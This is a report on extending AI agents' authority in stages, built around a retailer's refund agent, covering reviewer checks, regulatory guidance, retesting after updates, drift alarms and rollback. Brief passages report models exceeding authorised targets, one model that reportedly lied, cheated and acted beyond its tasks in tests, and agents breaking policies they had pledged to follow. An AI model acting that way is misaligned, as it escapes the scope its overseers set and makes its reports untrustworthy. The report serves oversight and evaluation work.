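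IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or modify the agent's actions and how long each review takes, and looking for reviewers whose pattern differs sharply from their colleagues'. It treats few rejections and short review times as possible signs of approval without scrutiny, but gives no threshold for either. The guidance includes no data on how quickly refund reviewers stop paying attention, so each organisation has to measure that itself.

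The rejection rate is hard to interpret alone, because a poor agent with inattentive reviewers can produce the same rate as a good agent with careful ones. If 6% of proposals are wrong and reviewers catch a fifth of them, they reject 1.2%. If 1.3% are wrong and reviewers catch nine-tenths, they also reject about 1.2%. Review times are ambiguous too, since twenty seconds may be enough for a cracked kettle with a clear photograph. It helps to log whether the reviewer opened the photograph and the order record. A reviewer who approves without opening either can't have checked the evidence, unless the approval screen displays it.

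Deliberately wrong proposals settle the question more directly. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to X-ray pictures of ordinary bags. The retailer could work as follows:

- Build each wrong proposal from a copy of an old request, so that no real customer is waiting for an answer.
- Give it a hidden mark that the payment system recognises, and have that system refuse to pay it even after approval. Test this block before the first reviewer sees a case.
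- Mix these cases into the queue at a low rate, such as 1%. Reviewers should know that such cases exist, but not which ones they are.
- Tell the reviewer the answer straight afterwards, and remove the case from the accounts and from the agent's accuracy figures.

With 100 planted errors in a month, the invented results might be:

| Planted error | Number | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Refund of twice the order's price | 25 | 25 |
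| Second refund on an order already refunded | 25 | 19 |
| Delivery charge that the policy excludes | 25 | 15 |
| Photograph of a different product | 25 | 11 |
| All | 100 | 70 |

Reviewers caught 70% of the planted errors, with a plausible range of 60% to 78%. If 6% of the agent's real proposals are wrong and those errors resemble the planted ones, about 1.8% of all proposals would be wrong and still be approved. The breakdown is more useful than the total because it shows that these reviewers notice a wrong figure on the approval screen but often miss an error they can find only by opening something else. The retailer could add the photograph and the payment history to the approval screen and repeat the test.

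That remedy conflicts a little with IMDA's advice to keep approval requests short, though IMDA also wants them to make the risk clear. Its account of CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, suggests that asking less often can also protect reviewers' attention. CodeBuddy reads files without approval, asks before it edits them, and explains complex commands in plain language. It can ask again about a command the user already allowed if a new version looks suspicious. At the refund desk, reviewers could stop approving case notes and spend the time on payments. For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests requiring a written justification before approval, which at least stops reviewers from approving them with a single click.

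### Does a good record support the next stage?

Extending responsibilities in stages assumes that success with smaller responsibilities is evidence about how an agent will handle larger ones. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, has tested this assumption in public by widening its cars' scope step by step. It has far more evidence than any retailer will collect, although its cars are not language-model agents.

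According to Waymo's analysis, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. An insurance industry institute independently found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile across four cities, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026).

On 11 November 2026, California nevertheless barred the cars from its freeways. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 six days earlier. In a separate incident, a car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt and no car hit anything, but the state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety".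 Similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction. Waymo took corrective action and gradually resumed freeway rides from late July, but the department said the cars kept entering construction zones.

The crash record and the ban are compatible. The 82% is an average over all miles, and *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo allowed freeway driving in only five of its 13 operating areas. Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California only in November 2025. Quartz (2026) notes analysts' concern that an earlier version of the record, which ran to March, came from pre-mapped urban roads. A car could mishandle every freeway closure it met without changing the average much. A car that enters a closure without hitting anybody also adds nothing to a count of injury crashes, even if workers had to jump out of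 its way.

Changes to the software weaken the record further. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's cars and software may differ from those that drove many of the recorded miles. The return to freeways in July illustrates a related problem. Even after millions of uneventful miles on open road, a company can show that it has fixed its cars' behaviour at construction sites only by driving them through construction sites.

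California had reason to act before a crash, because waiting for one would have meant relying on injuries as evidence. That reason holds even if its response seems strict, given that human drivers also stray into closures and nobody can say whether the cars were worse without a comparable count for them. The stages also limited the disruption because freeway driving was a separate permission. Waymo could pause it nationwide, keep testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, and continue to provide more than half a million rides a week on other streets.

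The refund agent's record has the same weakness. Six months of small refunds would give the retailer 36,000 cases, none of them above $50. It can still look for warnings within that range. Here is the invented 2% error rate for one month, divided by size:

| Refund | Requests | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $20 | 3,000 | 30 | 1% |
| $20 to under $40 | 2,000 | 40 | 2% |
| $40 to $50 | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
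| All | 6,000 | 120 | 2% |

The agent makes more mistakes as the sums grow. For requests above $50, an error rate of 5% is a better guess than 2%, and even 5% may be too low. At 5%, mistakes on these larger refunds would cost $40,000 a month instead of $16,000.

The retailer can test this guess cheaply by letting the agent pay a random 400 of the 4,000 larger requests on its own, sending the rest to reviewers, and having staff check all 400 afterwards. If the error rate is 5%, this trial costs about $4,000. Twenty errors in 400 cases give a plausible range of 3.3% to 7.6% for the error rate, which is enough to reject the assumption of 2%. The selection has to be random because staff would tend to choose easy cases.

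It also helps to change one thing at a time. Stage 4 as first planned makes three changes at once. The retailer could instead raise the refund cap while staff are still available, then let the agent work overnight, and add account details last. The agent's earlier record would then partly support each step. Its record of finding orders and reading photographs would still apply to larger refunds, but the retailer would need entirely new evidence that it can resist thieves trying to take over an account.

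### What official guidance asks for

The most cautious official guidance is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends deploying agents in phases and gradually increasing their access and autonomy. Organisations should evaluate agents continuously to decide when to widen their scope and when to reduce it after failures. But the guidance tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and to require human approval before any high-impact action. Designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval.

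The six agencies thus support extending responsibilities in stages, but only for low-risk tasks. Small refunds might qualify, but changing customers' sign-in details overnight, with nobody on duty, almost certainly would not. The agencies are cautious partly because they consider current evaluation methods sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly representative of real use. They also warn against reviewing permissions only once. In one of their scenarios, a purchasing agent gets broad access at launch, other agents come to trust it, and an attacker who compromises one minor tool can then approve payments without setting off an alert.

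IMDA takes a more permissive view. It says continuous human oversight of everything an agent does becomes impractical at scale, and recommends approval at significant checkpoints instead. It lists payments among the irreversible actions that may need approval, but also describes having a person approve only payments above a set amount. Stage 3 fits that arrangement. IMDA suggests that the harness refuse an action by default if the approval system fails or the supervisors are unreachable. When the framework launched in January 2026, Singapore's digital ministry said IMDA was also developing guidelines for testing agents. The May version recommends repeated tests of whole workflows in realistic settings, but sets no minimum results.

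American bank regulators have said less about agents. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April with two other agencies, excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing. For the statistical models it covers, it recommends further analysis and a review of controls whenever a bank extends a model beyond its original use. If a bank has to use a model before validating it, the guidance suggests limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. Those principles would suit a refund agent well. The regulators plan to ask banks and others for information about the use of agentic AI, according to a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks.

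In November the OCC gave its examiners a framework that covers agents, under the US government's new name for AI, "super intelligence". Under the framework, controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of failure grow. Risk depends on those consequences, the authority the bank gives the system and human oversight, not on how advanced the technology is. A simple program that can start payments may therefore pose more risk than a sophisticated model that only writes drafts. The framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). However, examiners now ask about AI governance, suppliers and kill switches in routine examinations, according to Tolomia's *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (2026).

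All three positions favour stricter control when the consequences are more serious. They differ on where an agent must stop, and none specifies how many successful cases justify the next step. An organisation still has to set that number itself, along with minimum standards fixed in advance.

### Is staging too slow?

Delaying an extension can also cause harm. Waymo (2026) estimates that its cars, which drive more than four million miles a week, prevent one crash with serious or fatal injuries every eight days. At that rate, keeping them off the road for a year would mean about 46 more such crashes. The estimate is a good argument against holding the cars back on streets where they have a strong record. It is a weaker argument for skipping a stage, because it applies to a new setting only if the cars are as safe there, and the stage is needed to establish that.

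For the retailer, the cost of delay is mostly staff time. If a review takes four minutes and an employee costs $30 an hour, each approval costs $2. Suppose reviewers catch 70% of errors, as in the planted test:

| | Small refunds | Larger refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Requests a month | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Error rate | 2% | 5% |
| Cost of reviewing all of them | $12,000 | $8,000 |
| Losses that the review prevents | $2,520 | $28,000 |
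| Error rate at which review pays for itself | 9.5% | 1.4% |

The critics are right about the small refunds. Approving each one costs nearly five times what it saves, so the retailer should stop requiring approval as soon as the agent meets its floors. For the larger refunds, approval saves $20,000 a month after costs, so removing it early would be expensive. These figures leave out harms that can't sensibly be priced, such as a stolen account, and the value of what the retailer learns from reviews.

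Another complaint is that a better model will arrive before the stages are complete and make much of the evidence obsolete. This is a real drawback, but collecting evidence need not take long. The retailer receives about 480 requests each working day, so it can gather the 200 cases for its second accuracy test in half a day. Most of the delay comes from labelling cases, holding meetings and signing forms, which an organisation can speed up without lowering its standards.

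Hsu and colleagues agree that banks are adopting agents more slowly than the agents' capabilities justify. They blame the lack of a shared way to show that an agent is reliable, and fear that a serious incident would lead to hasty, crude rules that also hold back useful agents. The April guidance has not filled that gap, since, according to American Banker, it leaves bankers to work out many concerns about AI agents on their own. If Hsu and colleagues are right, better evidence of reliability would let organisations adopt agents faster.

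The retailer can save the most time by collecting evidence for the next stage during the current one. While the agent pays refunds of up to $50 alone, it can also record what it would decide on larger requests before staff handle them. This gives the retailer 4,000 more decisions a month to compare with its staff's, though it has to pay for running the model and checking the disagreements. By the time the agent has shown that it can be trusted with small refunds, the retailer will already know which larger ones it tends to get wrong.

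## Retesting after changes and withdrawing authority

The refund agent has now met every floor and pays refunds of up to $50 alone. Its test results apply only to the deployment that was tested and the customers at that time. Since then, the provider may have updated the model, an engineer may have added a tool, a manager may have rewritten the instructions, and fraudsters may have learned which photographs get a refund, but the scorecard would still show every floor as met.

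Hsu and colleagues therefore limit how long a claim lasts. In both of their worked examples, it expires after one month or after a material change, whichever comes first. The one-month limit matters because fraudsters change their methods without notice.

### Which changes void a result

A Profile includes an invalidation list, which names the changes that void it or call for partial retesting. Hsu and colleagues would ordinarily void a Profile if the agent starts work in a new domain, gains a more consequential class of action or loses a critical control. They would also void it after any change to the model or harness that can alter the tested behaviour. They leave open which changes need only limited retesting, so the retailer has to decide that itself. It might sort three invented changes like this:

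| Change | Effect on the result | What the retailer reruns |
|---|---|---|
| The provider replaces the model with a newer version | Void | All eight rows of the scorecard |
| The returns policy allows 45 days for damaged goods instead of 30 | Partial retest | Accuracy and reasons for cases near either limit, plus a small sample of everything else |
| Staff get a new screen for reading the agent's log | None | Nothing, if the agent's input is unchanged |

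An engineer can check the last row by replaying 50 old cases and comparing the text that the harness sends to the model before and after the change. Any difference apart from times and case numbers calls for at least a partial retest. But this comparison can't detect changes on the provider's side.

### Updates that changed behaviour

On 5 August 2025, a routing fault at Anthropic began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the fault affected about 0.8% of requests at first. A routine change on 29 August to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Users had complained since early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from normal variation and opened an investigation only late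 in the month. It deployed a fix on 4 September. Its evaluations had missed the decline in quality, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and a customer who watched only the model's version number would have had no warning.

According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, three changes to the harness of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, made the agent's work worse in the spring of 2026.

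| Change | In effect | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | 34 |
| A fault that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | 15 |
| An instruction to keep replies short | 16 to 20 April | 4 |

Code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff all missed the fault. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause. The instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing, and Anthropic found a 3% drop on one evaluation only when it later ran a broader set. The retailer's test set should therefore include customers who come back to a conversation the next day, and the retailer should retest the agent even after adding a single sentence to its instructions.

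InfoQ (2026) describes an outside audit of the same period by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls. She found that the agent had shifted from researching first to editing first. Anthropic's account does not confirm all of her claims, but her method would also suit the retailer's refund agent. The retailer's logs show how often the agent opens the photograph before it pays a refund, and a sudden drop would be visible within a day.

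A newer model can also do worse in an old harness. In *AgentSPEX* (2026), two coding agents scored lower on the same software tasks with Claude Opus 4.6 than with 4.5. One fell from 78.0% to 71.2%, and the other from 76.8% to 75.6%, which could easily be chance. Good behaviour doesn't always carry over to the next version either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that this model never went beyond its authorised target in a test where GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time. Later that month, OpenAI decided not to release the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model had ignored instructions and acted beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests.

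Asking the new model whether it will follow the rules does not replace testing it. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, gave three open-weight models the same role description, memories and rules, then pressed them to break a policy. In all 5,760 runs, the model's answer beforehand was that it would comply strongly. The models still broke the policy in 2.9% to 6.2% of the runs that included the role description, memories and rules. Compliance differed significantly in two of the three pairs of models, by 3.3 and 2.5 percentage points, though the smaller difference only just reached significance and the study did not correct for multiple comparisons. The role description and memories raised one model's compliance by 5.8 points and made no clear difference to the other two. Instructions that make the refund agent act carefully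 today may therefore have little effect after an update.

### Comparing the old version with the new

*RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure of change between versions, the share of requests for which they choose different outcomes, such as paying, refusing or handing over:

D = P(old outcome ≠ new outcome)

Suppose the retailer runs both versions on 1,000 past cases and they differ on 80, so D is 8% (all figures invented). The retailer first needs to know how often two runs of the old version differ. If they differ on 4.5% of cases, the update has probably changed some decisions. Staff then read the 80 cases and find that the new version is right in 45 and the old one in 35. Accuracy has risen by one point, yet 35 customers would get a worse decision. If 20 of them had ordered several items, the new version probably has a fault in handling such orders, which can't be seen from the overall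 accuracy.

The retailer can't easily predict which cases an update will make worse. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) compared possible predictors, such as the model's confidence, across six updates and found that none worked best for every kind of task. *RADE* also warns that D misses changes within the same outcome. At a refund desk, these would include paying the wrong amount.

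*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a frozen set of test cases that includes every important past failure. *RADE* would add fresh cases. If a model grades the results, its version should stay fixed during the comparison. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), a grader that moved from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash lost 2.3% of its earlier correct judgements. When the test has to change, the old agent should take the new test too. OpenAI did this in September 2026, when it updated some of its alignment evaluations and added GPT-6 Astra's results on the new versions.

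### Monitoring live work

Retests don't reveal changes that nobody knows about, so the retailer also has to watch the agent's live work.

| Signal | What it covers | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Staff judge a random sample | A few hundred cases a week | A small rise in errors looks like chance |
| Alerts for broken rules, such as payment without opening the photograph | Every case | They catch only violations that somebody defined |
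| Share of cases the agent hands to staff | Every case | A fall may mean a better agent, or one that no longer notices its doubts |
| Share of decisions that staff later reverse | Mostly cases where a customer objects | Customers rarely object to a payment they weren't owed |

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists known difficulties drawn from three workshops and 87 papers. Organisations struggle to detect gradual changes and to decide how large a deviation should trigger a review. Correct answers to compare with the system's output are often late, expensive or unavailable. Logs are spread across several systems, and human checks fall behind as use grows. A refund desk has most of these problems. The retailer may discover a fraudulent claim only months later,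 when the same photograph appears on another order. The random sample is the only one of the four signals that estimates accuracy directly, but the retailer still has to decide how many errors are too many.

### Setting an alarm

Suppose the agent normally gets 2% of cases wrong and staff check 400 a week. They should find 8 errors on average, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 2.8. A common control limit is three standard deviations above the average, here 16.4, so 17 or more errors in a week trigger an alarm. If the error rate hasn't changed, that happens in about 0.3% of weeks, or about once in six years. But if the error rate doubles to 4%, the average is 16 errors, and the alarm sounds in only about 43% of weeks.

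The retailer can check more cases or carry evidence over from week to week. With a CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, staff add each week's errors to a running total and subtract 10, but never let the total fall below zero. The alarm sounds when the total reaches 10. Starting from zero, three weeks with 13, 14 and 13 errors would bring the total to 3, 7 and 10, triggering the alarm even though no single week reached 17.

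| Method | Time between false alarms | Average wait after a rise to 3% | Average wait after a rise to 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 cases a week, alarm at 17 errors | 6 years | 10 weeks | 2.3 weeks |
| 800 cases a week, alarm at 28 errors | 5 years | 4 weeks | 1.3 weeks |
| 400 cases a week, running total | 7 years | 5.5 weeks | 2.2 weeks |

The running total costs nothing extra and nearly halves the time it takes to detect the smaller rise, but it barely shortens the time for the larger one. Checking 800 cases a week shortens both, but at $2 a check, the extra 400 cost $800 a week. A rise to 4% costs about $830 a week in additional errors on small refunds, and the larger sample reveals it one week sooner, so the extra checks would pay for themselves only if such rises came almost every week. The retailer could therefore use the running total all year and double the sample for a few weeks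 after each known change.

These figures hold only if errors are independent. If fifty customers copy the same fraudulent message, errors will cluster and the alarm will sound more often.

### Stopping, going back and repairing

When the retailer has reason to withdraw the agent's authority, the order of its steps matters:

1. Stop new actions. Staff withdraw the payment credential, and the harness freezes open cases.
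2. Return to the last stage that passed. For this agent it is stage 2, where a person approves each refund.
3. Reverse what staff can still reverse. They can pay customers whom the agent wrongly refused, but probably can't recover money it sent by mistake.
4. Add the failure to the test set, with several variants of the case.
5. Retest, using new cases as well, and restore the authority only if the agent meets every floor.

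The second step is difficult because the agent passed stage 2 with the old model. If an update caused the failure, the retailer needs the earlier version back, but the provider may have withdrawn it. If so, staff would have to decide refunds themselves until the new version passes. Reverting a model can also lose some of the update's improvements. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, moving a grader from Llama 3 to 3.1 lost 6.7% of the older version's correct judgements, but moving it back lost 21.8% of the newer version's.

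The retailer also needs staff who can take the work back. Approving 6,000 small refunds a month at four minutes each takes 400 hours, which is the workload of two to three full-time employees. If those reviewers have moved to other jobs, managers will be tempted to leave a faulty agent running.

For the third step, staff should search the log from the date of the change, not the date of the alarm. If a fault lasted 15 days, like the one in Claude Code, they would have to search about 3,000 small refund requests.

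Withdrawals are common enough to plan for. Digital Journal's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* (2026) reports a global survey in which 74% of enterprises had rolled back at least one customer-facing agent after deployment.

### Why the conditions come before the promotion

Once the agent pays refunds alone, the savings are in the budget, and the manager who approved the promotion would have to admit a mistake to withdraw it. Seventeen errors in a week can then look like bad luck. Rao and colleagues quote a workshop participant who found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". The retailer should write its plan before the promotion, when nobody yet knows whom it will inconvenience. It might contain these conditions (invented):

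| Condition | Response |
|---|---|
| A prohibited action goes through, even once | Stop payments immediately |
| 22 or more errors in 400 checked cases | Stop payments and return to stage 2 |
| 17 to 21 errors, or a running total of 10 | Double the sample and look for the cause; stop payments if nobody finds it within two working days |
| The provider announces a new model version | Keep the old version until the new one passes; if that is impossible, staff decide refunds |
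| One month since the last retest | Rerun the frozen test set with fresh cases |

Seventeen errors lead to an investigation, not a withdrawal of authority, because even an error rate of 4% would meet the 92% accuracy floor. As calculated earlier, approving every small refund pays for itself only above an error rate of 9.5%. The agent keeps its authority under the same rule by which it earned it, which requires the sample to show that it meets the floor. At 22 errors in 400, the plausible range for the error rate extends to 8.2%, so the sample no longer shows this.

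An agent with a true error rate of 2% would almost never make 22 errors by chance, so managers who object to a fixed rule have little reason to fear that one unlucky week will get a good agent demoted. If that happened, a week of approvals for about 1,400 small refunds would cost $2,800.
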